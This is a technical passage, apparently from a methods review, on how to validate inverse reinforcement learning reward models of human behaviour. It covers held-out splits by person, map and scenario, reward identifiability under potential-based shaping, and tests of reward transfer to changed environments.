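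All three tests used held-out voyages, so the disagreement doesn't come from the choice of split. The likelihood tests one move at a time, and each prediction starts from the ship's real course. A generated route isn't corrected this way, so small errors can accumulate until the ship is going in circles.

### Studies that hold out people

Human studies are usually much smaller. In *Novelty is not surprise*, Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021) asked 12 people to find a goal image by clicking through a series of pictures. Each picture offered four actions. After a participant had reached the goal five times, the researchers swapped two of the pictures without warning. They wanted to know how people explore and adapt, so they fitted models of learning instead of inferring a reward. In the best model, unfamiliar pictures act as a reward of their own and surprising outcomes speed up learning.

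The researchers divided the participants into three folds of four, fitted one set of parameters to eight people at a time, and calculated the log-likelihood for each of the other four. The best model predicted 63% of the held-out participants' actions, compared with 25% for guessing. Its accuracy was 51% while they searched for the goal for the first time and 89% after they had some practice. The parameters come from the training participants, but the model also learns from everything the held-out participant has already done and seen.

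Xu and colleagues checked whether 12 participants were enough by simulating three groups of 12 from the winning model. Their method picked the right model for all three groups. Because all the simulated participants had the same parameters, this shows only that data from 12 people can distinguish the models if everyone learns in the same way. The check didn't test how well 12 people represent a varied population.

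Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested a learned reward on just one new person. They used recordings of two people reaching for a vertical bar from five starting postures, with 20 trials per posture. For each posture, they took 10 of the first person's trials and inferred how much weight that person gave to seven costs, such as energy use and joint acceleration. They then predicted the first person's other 10 trials and all 20 of the second person's. The predicted joint angles were off by about 8 degrees on average for both people.

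Mehrdad and colleagues suggest that the costs may be the same for everyone, but two people are too few to establish that. If the population contained two equally common and very different types of reacher, two people chosen at random would be of the same type half the time. The original dataset has 20 people, so one could use the same method to hold out each of them in turn.

### Personal rewards and individual style

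Huang and colleagues compared personal rewards with a general one in their highway study. They fitted a personal reward to each of 100 drivers and a general reward to 150 driving scenes from 20 vehicles. For each reward, they took the three most likely maneuvers and measured the distance from the car's actual position after five seconds to the nearest of the three predicted endpoints. The average error was 2.066 meters for the personal rewards and 2.681 meters for the general one. Assuming constant velocity gave an error of 4.986 meters, so the general reward achieved about four-fifths of the personal rewards' improvement over that baseline.

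The difference between personal and general rewards is weak evidence of lasting preferences, because the personal rewards had the advantage of being tested on the same trip they were trained on, and partly on the same movements. Huang and colleagues took 50 five-second pieces from each pass and randomly chose 35 for training and 15 for testing. The pieces add up to 250 seconds, but a pass lasts at most 70, so they must overlap heavily. If the 20 vehicles used to train the general reward were not among the 100 test vehicles, its score of 2.681 meters is fair for new drivers, but the study has no comparable score for a known driver on another trip.

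The personal rewards also depended more on accurate information about other cars. When the researchers replaced the recorded traffic with a forecast, the error rose to 2.316 meters for the personal rewards and 2.722 meters for the general one, which cut the advantage of the personal rewards by about a third.

A researcher may want a reward that predicts other people badly. Muelling, Boularias and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Strategy in Table Tennis using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, inferred a reward from table tennis matches to find out what made an expert's strategy different. The reward distinguished the expert from players with other skill levels and styles, which it could not have done if it had fit everyone equally well.

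The walking study by Zhang and colleagues could support a similar comparison. They found clear differences in the rewards of people who had received the same instructions, but they always predicted a person's walk from other walks by that person. The study had 25 participants, so a researcher could also predict each person's walks from those of the other 24 and see how much accuracy the personal rewards add.

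### What a small group can show

A demonstrator split can only test a model on the kinds of people in the study. If one person in ten has a certain driving style, a random sample of two people will miss that style 81% of the time, a sample of 12 will miss it 28% of the time, and a sample of 24 will miss it 8% of the time. When the style is missing, the held-out score doesn't measure how the model handles it. Recording more trips per person makes the estimate for that person more precise but doesn't add new kinds of people.

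Small groups are better at disproving the claim that one reward fits everyone than at estimating how a new person would score. The linear reward scored −5.04 on a single Arctic vessel, which is much worse than chance, so it is a poor model of that ship however well it does on average over the other 40 test vessels. Individual scores are therefore worth reporting next to the average, even in a study with too few people for a reliable estimate.

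## How do shared maps, goals and scenarios inflate held-out likelihood?

A demonstrator split of the driving data tests a model on new people, but they drive on the same six maps as the drivers in the training data. With four drivers held out, the training data still contain 100 trips on each map. If most people take the same road at a junction, a model can predict a new driver's choice there without capturing why people take that road.

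Trips can share a destination or a traffic scenario as well as a map. If the same truck pulls out at the same moment each time a scenario is run, a model given the scenario number and the time can learn that people brake after 14 seconds, and it will then predict a new person's braking too. Similarly, in eye tracking, a heat map of where 20 people looked in a photograph is a good guide to where the 21st will look, but it is useless for a different photograph.

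### Storing places instead of reasons

A reward can have one free value for every road or cell on a map, as in the goal maps that Ashwood and colleagues fitted to mice in a labyrinth. It can instead be a weighted sum of features that exist on any map, such as travel time and traffic.

Suppose each of the six maps has one important junction with two roads. One road is faster, which raises its Q value by 2. Each map also has a quirk that the researcher's features leave out, such as a confusing sign. The quirk adds 1 to the fast road's advantage on three maps and subtracts 1 on the other three. All drivers want the same things, so they take the fast road with probability 0.953 on the first three maps and 0.731 on the others. With enough data, two reward models score as follows, in nats per decision:

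| Reward model | New people on the six maps | A seventh map |
|---|---|---|
| One free value per road | −0.387 | −0.693 |
| One weight on travel time | −0.437 | −0.437 |

The first model fits each map's quirk exactly, while the second predicts the fast road with probability 0.842 everywhere. The first model therefore scores 0.05 nats higher under a demonstrator split. But it has no values for the roads on a seventh map, so its predictions there are at chance. Its score is even lower if the researcher labels roads by grid position and reuses the old values, falling to −1.18 if the fast road is equally likely to be on either side of the new junction.

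One free value per road is still the better choice for an app that serves only these six maps, and −0.387 is then a fair score. As an estimate for other maps, the score is inflated because the prediction and the held-out choice both reflect the quirk of the same map. The same kind of covariance made scores on known drivers too high as estimates for new drivers.

Features can also identify specific places. If only one map has a toll bridge, the weight on toll bridges will fit whatever people did near that bridge. A neural-network reward can recognize a junction by an unusual combination of ordinary features, such as road length, number of lanes and distance to a school. Shared goals create a similar problem. If every destination is in the north of its map, a reward for heading north will predict new drivers' routes well until someone drives to a destination in the south. Recording more people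 on the same maps doesn't fix this, because six maps provide only six examples of how a layout affects choices.

### Near-copies of routes and maps

Holding out a map works only if the training data don't contain the same map in a different form, such as a mirror image. Researchers often add mirror images to enlarge a training set. Kim and colleagues added a left–right mirrored copy of each training episode in their pedestrian-crossing task. They had already set aside the test layouts and they scored only original episodes, so no test episode had a mirrored copy in the training data. If they had mirrored the data first and then split it at random, many test episodes would have had one.

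A researcher can detect rotated or mirrored copies of grid maps by generating all eight versions of each map (four rotations, each with and without a flip), sorting them by a fixed rule, and using the first as the map's identifier. Maps with the same identifier then go into the same fold.

Trips can also be near-copies of each other if everyone on a map drives from the same start to the same goal. Each held-out trip then has 119 near-copies on that map, and the start-goal pair can be the split unit.

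On a real road network, trips usually overlap only in part. One measure of overlap is the length of road that two trips share, divided by the total length of road that either uses. Two 10-kilometer trips with 8 kilometers in common have an overlap of 8/12, or 0.67. The researcher could group trips that overlap by more than 0.5, say, and hold out whole groups. But if trip A overlaps that much with B, and B with C, all three end up in the same group even if A and C overlap by less than 0.5. In a busy city, such chains may link nearly every trip into one giant group. It is then more practical to hold out a whole district, with a buffer around it like the ones that Roberts and colleagues placed around test cells.

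How strict the grouping should be depends on what the model is meant to predict. Commuters repeat their routes, so a test of predicting tomorrow's commute should keep near-copies of the test trips in the training data. For predicting new routes, a useful baseline copies the action from the most similar training trip. If a reward model barely beats this baseline, its score is weak evidence that it has learned anything beyond the routes in the training data.

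### Holding out people and maps together

In an environment split, the held-out map has new roads but the same dynamics, so turning left still takes the car onto the road on the left. The researcher computes Q on the new map from the inferred reward and scores the drivers' choices there. All 24 drivers are still in the training data, so this split doesn't test new people.

A crossed split tests how well a model predicts trips by new people and on new maps. Suppose the researcher holds out 6 of 24 people and 2 of 6 maps. The training set is the 360 trips that the other 18 people made on the other 4 maps. The remaining 360 trips involve a new person, a new map or both.

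To compute example scores for the four cells, suppose again that drivers choose between two roads. This time, a driver's taste raises or lowers the difference in Q between the roads by 1, and a map's quirk raises or lowers it by 1.5. The model has learned the shift for every driver and map in training. For a new driver or map, it averages over the two possible shifts.

| Test trips | Number of trips | What the score estimates | Example score |
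|---|---|---|---|
| Known person, known map | 72 held out of 360 | Another trip by a participant on one of the study's maps | −0.466 |
| New person, known map | 120 | A trip by someone else on one of the study's maps | −0.535 |
| Known person, new map | 180 | A participant's trip on an unfamiliar map | −0.647 |
| New person, new map | 60 | A trip by someone else on an unfamiliar map | −0.693 |

In this example, held-out log-likelihood drops by 0.069 nats for a new person, 0.181 for a new map, and 0.227 for both together, which is less than the sum of the separate drops. So a researcher who has run a demonstrator split and an environment split separately can't add the two drops to find the score for a new person on a new map.

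The first row requires holding out some trips by known people on known maps. Otherwise, the only score for that cell would be a training score, and the drop to the other cells would mix ordinary overfitting with the effect of new people or maps. For this row, the researcher holds out one of the five trips that each person made on each map, but the other four stay in training and may be near-copies of it. A stricter version holds out all five trips for some pairs of person and map, so the model has to combine what it learned about the person on other maps with what it learned about the map from other people.

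This design leaves only 288 of the 720 trips for training, compared with 600 in an ordinary six-fold split. The 120 trips by new people and the 180 on new maps can't go into training, because those people and maps would no longer be new. All four scores come from the same fitted model, so they are comparable, but each is probably lower than a model trained on all the data would get. Rotating through four groups of six people and three pairs of maps takes 12 fits and puts every trip in the last cell exactly once.

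Held-out trips by known drivers also share sessions, and therefore moods, with some of the training trips. Part of the drop in likelihood for new drivers may be due to the new day, unless the researcher also holds out a session for each known driver.

### Viewers and videos

Moreno-Alcayde, Traver and Leiva (2023), in *Sneaky emotions*, compared several splits on a crossed dataset, in which 32 people each watched the same 40 one-minute music videos while electrodes recorded their brain activity (EEG). A neural network predicted from a few seconds of EEG whether the viewer had rated the video as pleasant. The viewers and videos are crossed in the same way as the drivers and maps, although the task isn't IRL.

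The network was right about 50% of the time when whole people were held out, even though it had trained on other people's responses to the same videos. It was also right about 50% of the time when whole videos were held out, even though it had trained on the same people. Always answering "pleasant" would have been right 55% of the time. So shared context inflates a score only if it contains something the model can learn and reuse.

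When the researchers then moved 16% of the test people's data into training, accuracy on the test segments rose to 75%. Moving 16% of the test videos' data instead raised it to 73%. With a smaller test set and 64% of the test people's data in training, accuracy reached 86%.

Much of this improvement probably came from neighboring timesteps rather than from familiar people and videos. Each one-minute recording has a single label, which all its segments inherit. If segments of one recording are in both training and test, the network can recognize the recording and reuse the label. Consistent with this, accuracy rose more when the segments were shorter, and rose further when they overlapped. Accuracy was highest, at 88%, when Moreno-Alcayde and colleagues trained on earlier parts of each recording and tested on its last 12 seconds.

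The study omits two useful test conditions: a new person watching a new video, and a person and video that are both in the training data, but with that person's whole recording of that video held out. The second would show whether a network can combine what it has learned about a person with what it has learned about a video when it can't use neighboring seconds of the same recording.

### Pedestrians and drivers in unfamiliar scenes

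In their study of variable foresight, Kim and colleagues held out environments but kept every participant in training. In the crossing task, 52 people steered a figure across several roads within 30 seconds while avoiding cars. In the highway task, 47 people drove as fast as they could on a three-lane road and tried to overtake 35 other cars before running out of fuel. The researchers held out 8 of 40 street layouts and 4 of 22 traffic scenarios, and balanced these held-out scenes on participants' success rates and episode length.

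Their model has four planners that sum the same reward over different numbers of steps, from 2 to 10 in the crossing task and from 12 to 24 on the highway. A small network, the router, sets each planner's weight based on the current state. The researchers fitted a separate model to each participant and averaged the results over participants and training runs. The table shows log-likelihoods in nats per decision and, in parentheses, the share of decisions for which the model's top choice was right.

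| Model | Crossing, new layouts | Highway, new scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation network, no reward | −0.95 (69%) | −0.62 (79%) |
| Simple rule based on time to collision | −1.17 (49%) | −0.67 (79%) |
| Reward with look-ahead that varies by state | −1.58 (65%) | −1.51 (72%) |
| Same planners, with weights fixed within an episode | −1.66 (62%) | −1.74 (67%) |
| Reward with a single look-ahead | −2.11 (61%) | −2.68 (65%) |
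| Standard AIRL | −15.67 (55%) | −4.42 (63%) |

The reward-learning model with variable look-ahead did better than the other reward-learning models on both tasks. On the highway, it had a better likelihood than each of them for all 47 drivers in every training run. But a network that only imitated the recorded actions predicted both groups better, and so did the simple rule when measured by likelihood.

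The highway drivers did not change the controls in 79% of held-out decisions, so always predicting "no change" would be more accurate than any of the reward models. Always assigning each of the five actions its overall frequency as its probability would score about −0.77, far above −1.51.

For the crossing task, Kim and colleagues also scored the same fitted models on the layouts used for training. These results come from one training run with a shorter router fit, so the held-out scores differ slightly from those above.

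| Model | Training layouts | Held-out layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation network | −0.74 (77%) | −0.94 (69%) |
| Time-to-collision rule | −1.12 (49%) | −1.17 (49%) |
| Variable look-ahead | −1.30 (71%) | −1.51 (65%) |
| Standard AIRL | −14.19 (57%) | −15.27 (54%) |

The time-to-collision rule is too simple to memorize much, and it lost only 0.05 nats. This suggests that the held-out layouts were only slightly harder to predict. The imitation network and the variable look-ahead model each lost about 0.20 nats, so most of their loss probably comes from overfitting.

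The overfitting grew when the researchers fitted the router for longer. On the eight held-out layouts, the variable look-ahead model scored −1.58 when the router was fitted for 500 steps, and −2.20, with 64% accuracy, when it was fitted for 10,000. In earlier runs, the researchers had also fitted the router for 10,000 steps, but had trained on every episode. In the first of those runs, the model scored −1.41 on its own training data, with 77% accuracy. The in-sample results alone would not have shown that the longer fit was worse.

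None of these gaps isolates the effect of shared layouts, because memorizing the trips also raises the score on training data. In the crossing task, shared layouts could hardly have inflated the score. Each model learned from one person, whose eight held-out episodes covered eight layouts, which suggests that people met each shared layout only once. If so, any held-out trip would have been on a layout new to that person's model, and an ordinary trajectory split would have tested nearly the same thing.

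Holding out scenarios mattered more on the highway, where each driver had eight held-out episodes but only four held-out scenarios. A random split by trajectory could have put one drive in the training set and another through the same traffic in the test set. The study doesn't include that split, so how much it would have inflated held-out likelihood is unknown.

The design tests how well a model of a known person predicts that person in an unfamiliar scene under the same rules. It can't show how the model would do with new people. Nor can it show whether the pedestrians' rewards would be the same on another day, because they completed both 20-minute sessions in one visit, with a five-minute break between them. The researchers scored policies they had already trained, so the test also doesn't show what behavior the reward would produce if it were used to plan from scratch on a new layout.

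The same recordings could support a crossed split, which holds out both people and layouts. The 52 pedestrians and 40 layouts form 2,080 pairs. If a researcher fitted one shared model and held out 13 people and 8 layouts, the person and layout would both be known in 1,248 pairs, only the person would be new in 416, only the layout would be new in 312, and both would be new in 104. Each pair seems to have only one trip, so if a trip by a known person on a known layout were held out, the training data would contain no other trip by that person on that layout. Comparing the model's predictions for that trip with its predictions for the same person on a new layout would show how much other people's trips on the same layout help.

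### When each place has its own people

A crossed split needs people who appear in more than one place. Suppose instead that the 24 drivers live in six towns, four to a town, and each drives only in their own town. The data then contain no trips by a known driver on a new map. Holding out a town also removes its drivers, so the score estimates only the case in which both the driver and the map are new. If the score is low, the researcher can't tell whether the new streets or the new drivers caused it.

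The reward is also ambiguous. If drivers in one town avoid the highway, they may dislike highways, or their highway may have a bad junction. The Arctic ship data had a milder version of this problem, since most of the ships' apparent habits came from the routes they sailed. Recording a few drivers in two towns would help separate the two explanations, although people who drive in several towns may not be typical.

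Partial overlap causes the opposite problem, because people from the held-out place may also be in the training data. *Beyond Trial-and-Error* (2024) reports a model that predicts which users abandon Reddit after it bans their community. The researchers held out each of 15 banned communities in turn and trained the model on the other 14. The paper warns that a large overlap in membership between communities can leak information about the test users. To get a score for new people in a new community, a researcher can remove the shared users from training. Scoring the shared users separately instead would show how much familiarity with a person helps.

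*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) provides the largest example of separate tests for new people and new tasks. It introduces Centaur, a language model that doesn't infer rewards but is fine-tuned to predict people's choices in psychology experiments from plain-text descriptions. Its training dataset, Psych-101, covers more than 60,000 participants, 160 experiments and over 10 million choices.

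In the first test, Centaur predicted held-out participants better than existing cognitive models did. Its training data included other people's choices in the same experiments, so this test corresponds to new drivers on known maps. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* also reports that Centaur generalized to new cover stories, changed task structures and entirely new domains. For the driving data, comparable tests might rename the streets, add a third road to every junction, or replace driving with another activity.

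Most participants in a collection like this probably took part in only one experiment, so a new experiment usually brings new people as well. The tests then can't measure how much knowing a person's choices in other tasks would help. The language model behind Centaur could also have been trained on descriptions of published experiments before the fine-tuning began, so a new experiment may not be entirely new to the model.

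## Can any held-out score show that the inferred reward carries over to a new environment?

A traffic planner may want to know how drivers will respond when the city reverses its one-way streets. Nobody has recorded those trips yet, so the planner needs a reward that still predicts behavior when the same turn leads somewhere else. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, connect this need to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that a model of people's decision rules can fail when a policy changes their circumstances, because people adapt their rules in response.

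No held-out score from the original streets can show that a reward will meet the planner's need, because many different rewards imply exactly the same behavior on those streets.

### Different rewards, same behavior

Because the log probability of an action under the softmax rule is Q(s, a) − V(s), the reward must be

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a\mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

With enough data, a researcher can learn the policy π and the dynamics P, but not V. Cao and colleagues prove that whatever number V assigns to each state, the formula gives a reward under which people would behave exactly as observed. On a map with 100 junctions and three roads at each, a reward has 300 values. The choice probabilities at each junction sum to 1, so they supply only 200 independent numbers and leave 100 values undetermined.

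All these rewards give every action in every state the same probability, so they get the same score on held-out timesteps, trips, sessions and people, no matter how much data is recorded. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, such as a car's position and steering angle. It adds that behavior also doesn't determine the reward in situations people never encounter.

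### Potential-based shaping

The rewards that tie differ by a pattern called potential-based shaping. A potential Φ assigns a number to each state, and shaping adds the discounted change in potential to the reward for each move:

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a whole trip, the additions cancel except at the ends. If the potential is zero where the trip finishes, they sum to −Φ(s₀), which depends on the starting point but not on the route. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that such a change never alters which policy is best. They also proved that, without more knowledge of the environment, the only other change guaranteed to preserve the best policy is multiplying the reward by a positive number. Shaping also leaves the softmax policy unchanged, because it lowers Q by Φ(s) for every action in state s. Multiplying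 the reward does change softmax probabilities, so held-out likelihood can detect it if the noise level is fixed.

Shaping is harmless under any dynamics as long as the bonus depends on where the person actually ends up. But many IRL models write the reward as a function of state and action only, which means averaging over the next state:

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

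The training dynamics P are now part of the reward. If an action leads to a different state in the new environment, its bonus still reflects where it led in training, and the predicted behavior can change.

### Swapping the doors

Suppose a person in a hall chooses between two doors. The left door leads to room A, which the person values at 1, and the right door leads to room B, which the person values at 0. The trip ends when the person enters either room, and there is no discounting. The person goes left with probability 0.731.

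A potential of 1 in room A and 0 elsewhere moves the reward from being in the room to entering it. As a function of state and action, the shaped reward is 1 for going left. The table shows the scores, in nats per decision, before and after someone swaps the rooms behind the doors.

| Inferred reward | Original doors | Swapped doors |
|---|---|---|
| Being in room A is worth 1 | −0.582 | −0.582 |
| Moving into room A is worth 1 | −0.582 | −0.582 |
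| Going left is worth 1 | −0.582 | −1.044 |

With the original doors, the three rewards tie under every split. A new building with the same rules doesn't separate them either if room A is always on the left. After the swap, the person goes right with probability 0.731, but the third reward still predicts left with that probability, so it scores far below the chance score of −0.693.

People could also both value room A and prefer going left. Suppose they go left 73% of the time with the original doors and right 60% of the time after the swap. In log-odds, the room's value and the preference for going left then add up to 1.0 and differ by 0.4, so room A is worth 0.7 and going left is worth 0.3. Only data from both layouts can separate the two.

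### How different must the environments be?

Cao and colleagues prove that two environments can determine the reward up to an added constant. They assume that people have the same reward in both and follow the softmax rule, and that the researcher knows the policies and dynamics exactly. The environments must also differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the method fails if shaping the reward with one potential in the first environment and a different one in the second can produce the same new reward.

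Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this condition into a calculation. For each action a, let P¹ₐ and P²ₐ be the tables of transition probabilities in the two environments. The researcher stacks these tables for all k actions and checks the rank, which is the number of independent columns:

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix} = 2|S|-1$$

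The matrix has 2|S| columns because each of the |S| states has an unknown value in each of the two environments. When the task goes on forever, one degree of freedom always remains, because adding a constant to every reward changes no choice. On trips that end at a destination, like those of the Arctic ships, adding a constant can change the choices.

Swapping the doors doesn't satisfy the condition. Suppose the person returns to the hall after each visit and chooses again. There are three states, so the rank would have to be 5, but it is 4. The swap distinguishes a liking for room A from a liking for the left door, but it doesn't determine how much the person likes the hall. A bonus for being in the hall and an offsetting penalty for being in either room wouldn't change the person's choices, because they alternate between hall and room whichever door they choose.

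This may not matter to the researcher. Rolland and colleagues prove that the rewards consistent with behavior in two environments all give the correct behavior in a third if and only if observing people in the third would not narrow the reward down any further. The two door layouts are enough to predict choices in a building where each door leads to a random room, but not in one where the person can stay in the hall.

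Some ambiguity about the reward remains no matter how many environments the researcher observes. If a driver's state includes the weather, the researcher can add a bonus for sunshine to the reward without affecting any choice, because drivers can't change the weather. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any variable that evolves independently of everything else in the state. In a simulated grid with changing winds, they could never recover the full reward, but after observing behavior under four wind distributions, they could predict behavior under any other.

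Restricting the reward to a few features makes it easier to identify. In a model of a firm's investments with 400 states, the rank was 552 instead of the required 799, but when Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities, such as sales and investment, they recovered the weights exactly. Most reward models of human behavior use a short list of features, so their rewards are less ambiguous than the general theory suggests. But the restriction can be wrong. For example, a model that allows only rewards for places would represent any preference for going left as a reward for being in room A.

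### When the environments barely differ

The rank condition can hold even when the data can't distinguish opposite rewards. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with a good state worth 1 and a bad state worth 0. In the first environment, actions have no effect on the next state. In the second, one action in the bad state raises the probability of staying there by a small amount β. The rank condition holds for any β above zero.

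With β = 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.9, a person with the true reward takes that action 49.8% of the time. A person with the opposite reward, who prefers the bad state, takes it 50.2% of the time. A researcher would need about 200,000 choices in that state before the expected difference in total log-likelihood reached twice its standard deviation. Yet in a third environment, where people in the good state can choose to stay, a person with the true reward would stay 66% of the time and a person with the opposite reward 36%.

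Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle. In each environment, the reward changes that leave behavior the same form a flat subspace, and principal angles measure how differently two such subspaces are oriented. The smallest angle is always zero because both contain the constant shifts. The next one, θ₂, determines how well the reward transfers. If the people in both environments are within ε̂ of optimal under the inferred reward, then in any new environment the resulting behavior is within

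$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta_h\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}$$

of optimal under the true reward. The constants η_h and σ depend on the type of noise in people's choices and on the task. When the angle is small, halving it makes the bound about four times as large.

They also prove that a reward inferred from a single environment transfers approximately to environments with similar dynamics. The guarantee weakens as the largest angle between the old and new environments grows. For example, a reward inferred from today's streets might still apply after one lane closes, but not after every one-way street is reversed.

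These are worst-case guarantees, and their constants can be very large. For softmax choices, they grow exponentially with how far ahead people look. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the theory on simulated agents in a windy grid, with 1,000 to a million demonstrations per environment. Transfer improved as stronger winds made the two training environments differ more. The imaginary driving data have only 720 trips in total, so a large change in the environment would help more than a few extra trips.

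### Scoring people under changed dynamics

The most direct test is to record people after the dynamics change. A researcher could close a bridge or reverse the one-way streets in a driving simulator. They would then keep the reward inferred from the original streets, recompute Q with the new dynamics and score its predictions of the drivers' choices. The same people should drive in both versions.

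One useful baseline is the old policy, with every action's probability unchanged. After the door swap, this baseline scores −1.044 and the room reward scores −0.582, so knowing the reward improves the score by 0.462 nats per decision. An imitation network has the same weakness as the old policy unless its inputs include where each door now leads. Beating an imitation network in this test is much stronger evidence for a reward than matching the network on the original streets.

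The score should focus on decisions where the candidate rewards give different predictions. If only one decision in 20 involves a changed road, averaging over all decisions shrinks a gap of 0.462 nats to 0.023. Reporting the score for changed junctions separately keeps the gap visible.

A low score doesn't prove that the reward is wrong, because people may not have noticed the change. If nobody has noticed the door swap, people still go left 73% of the time, so the correct reward (for room A) scores −1.044 and the incorrect one (for going left) scores −0.582. If half of them have noticed, both rewards score −0.813. Telling people about the change, or letting them practice and scoring early and late choices separately, helps to rule out this explanation.

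A wrong planning model can cause a similar failure. Suppose the left door now leads to room B, and the right door leads to an empty corridor with room A at the far end. A person who looks only one step ahead sees nothing of value behind either door and chooses at random. A model that has the correct reward but assumes full foresight gives the right door a probability of 0.731 and scores −0.813, which is worse than chance.

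Refitting the reward to the new behavior won't reveal the error if the reward is unrestricted. Cao and colleagues proved that for any policy in a single environment, there is a reward that reproduces it, even if people plan quite differently from the model. It is more informative to fit one reward to both environments together and compare its held-out score with that of two separate rewards. If the shared reward does much worse, either people's preferences changed or the model of their beliefs and planning is wrong. Repeating the comparison with a shorter look-ahead can help show which.

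### Letting an agent act on the reward

To test reward transfer, the researcher holds the inferred reward fixed, computes a policy for the new environment and observes how that policy behaves. In a simulation with a known true reward, the natural measure is how much of that reward the policy loses, which is how Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour define transferability. With human data, the researcher has to compare the policy's behavior with people's behavior or measure an outcome, such as whether the agent reaches its destination.

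After the door swap, an agent with the room reward reaches room A 73% of the time, compared with 27% for an agent with the left-door reward. But if the researcher measures only whether the agent leaves the hall, both agents succeed every time. An outcome measure that leaves out what the person cares about can fail to reveal an error in the reward.

A good reward can also fail because the agent didn't learn to pursue it. Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged but can make it much easier or harder for a learning algorithm to find. In a small enough environment, the researcher can avoid this problem by computing the best policy exactly. Otherwise, the researcher can train an agent on a known reward in the same environment to check whether the algorithm can solve the task.

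Likelihood and reward transfer can also rank rewards differently, as they did for the Arctic ships, so neither can stand in for the other.

### A test with altruism

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) used reward transfer in *Culturally-attuned AI* to test whether an agent could learn a cultural group's altruism and apply it elsewhere. They recruited 190 US residents who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino to play a cooking game based on *Overcooked*. Players made onion soup for points and could spend time giving onions to another cook, who had to walk farther for them. The participants didn't know that the other cook was a computer program.

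In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. Oliveira and colleagues inferred a reward for each group from that round, using recordings of what participants did after picking up an onion. They then applied the two rewards, without refitting, to six new kitchen layouts that made sharing easier or harder. For each layout, they divided the average reward along a sharing route by the average along a cooking route. The ratio was higher for the Latino group's reward in all six.

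The last test used a different game. At each step, an agent with a regular income could keep its money or donate one unit to a poorer agent. The researchers translated two features by hand. "Other agent has onion" became "other agent has the resource", valued at 0.27 for the Latino group and 0.08 for the White group. "Onions in pot" became "I have the resource", valued at 1 for both. They added a penalty for running out of money and trained one agent on each group's reward. The agent with the Latino group's values donated more often.

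This shows that the rewards can produce different behavior in a new task, but not that they predict people's behavior there, because no people played in the six new layouts or the donation game. The agent with the larger value for the other's resources gave more away, which is unsurprising given the hand-made translation. Oliveira and colleagues say future research should test whether the two groups of people differ in the donation game. If each participant played both games, a researcher could fit a reward to the cooking and calculate the held-out log-likelihood of the donations.

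### The generalization criterion

In *Model Comparisons and Model Selections Based on Generalization Criterion Methodology*, the psychologists Busemeyer and Wang (2000) describe fitting a model in one experimental design and testing it in another. They call this the generalization criterion and trace the idea to work by Mosier in 1951. They argue against relying on cross-validation because, with a very large sample, the training and test data look almost identical, so the model that fits best, usually the most flexible one, also predicts best.

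In their method, the researcher estimates each model's parameters in the first design and checks that the estimates are precise. The researcher then calculates what each model predicts in the second design. If the predictions don't differ, the researcher needs a different second design. Once they do, the researcher compares them with the data, keeping the parameters fixed. For the two door rewards, requiring different predictions would rule out any test building with room A on the left.

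Busemeyer and Wang simulated choices between risky options, fitted three models to 17 conditions with small or medium payoffs, and tested them on 12 with large ones. A six-parameter model fit the first 17 conditions best, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. Its lead over a two-parameter model was about 0.002 nats per choice. With large payoffs, the six-parameter model fell 1.55 nats per choice short of the true model, while the two-parameter model fell 0.006 short. A one-parameter model, which had fit worst at first, fell 0.13 short. The simulation's setup gave the two-parameter model an advantage, because it was the only one of the three to include a key term from the equation that generated the choices. Even so, the results show that a model with a small lead within one design can predict much worse than its rivals in another.

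The criterion assumes that people's parameters stay the same across designs. Busemeyer and Wang allow a weaker version, in which the researcher estimates a few new parameters in the second design, the same number for every model. In IRL, that could mean refitting only each model's noise level, as with the tired driver.

*Comparison of decision learning models using the generalization criterion method* (Ahn, Busemeyer and colleagues, 2008) applied the method to people. Participants completed two gambling tasks, and the researchers used each person's parameters from one task to predict that person's choices in the other. They compared eight models of learning rather than inferred rewards, but the design would suit IRL because it keeps the person the same while changing the environment, which the altruism study didn't do.

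### Economic models and flexible algorithms

*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) measured how well models' predictions transfer between groups of people who had evaluated lotteries. For each lottery, the models predicted the certain payment that a person would consider equally good. The paper compared two economic models, expected utility and prospect theory, with two flexible black-box algorithms, including random forests.

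When the training and test data came from the same group, the black boxes did slightly better for most groups. To compare predictions for a new group, Andrews and colleagues divided each model's error by the lowest error that any of the models achieved when fitted directly to that group. A ratio of 1 means that the transferred model predicted as well as the best model fitted directly to the new group. The 81% forecast interval, which should contain a new group's ratio with at least 81% probability, ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The intervals overlap, so prospect theory isn't always better, but it has much less risk of a very large error.

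The black boxes seem to have done worse mainly because of new lotteries, rather than because they learned the quirks of particular groups. When Andrews and colleagues used only groups that had evaluated the same lotteries, the intervals for all the methods were nearly identical. For IRL, this suggests that a demonstrator split alone could miss the main advantage of a simple reward model over a flexible one. However, the study didn't infer rewards from sequences of actions, so its numbers don't predict how large that advantage would be for drivers.

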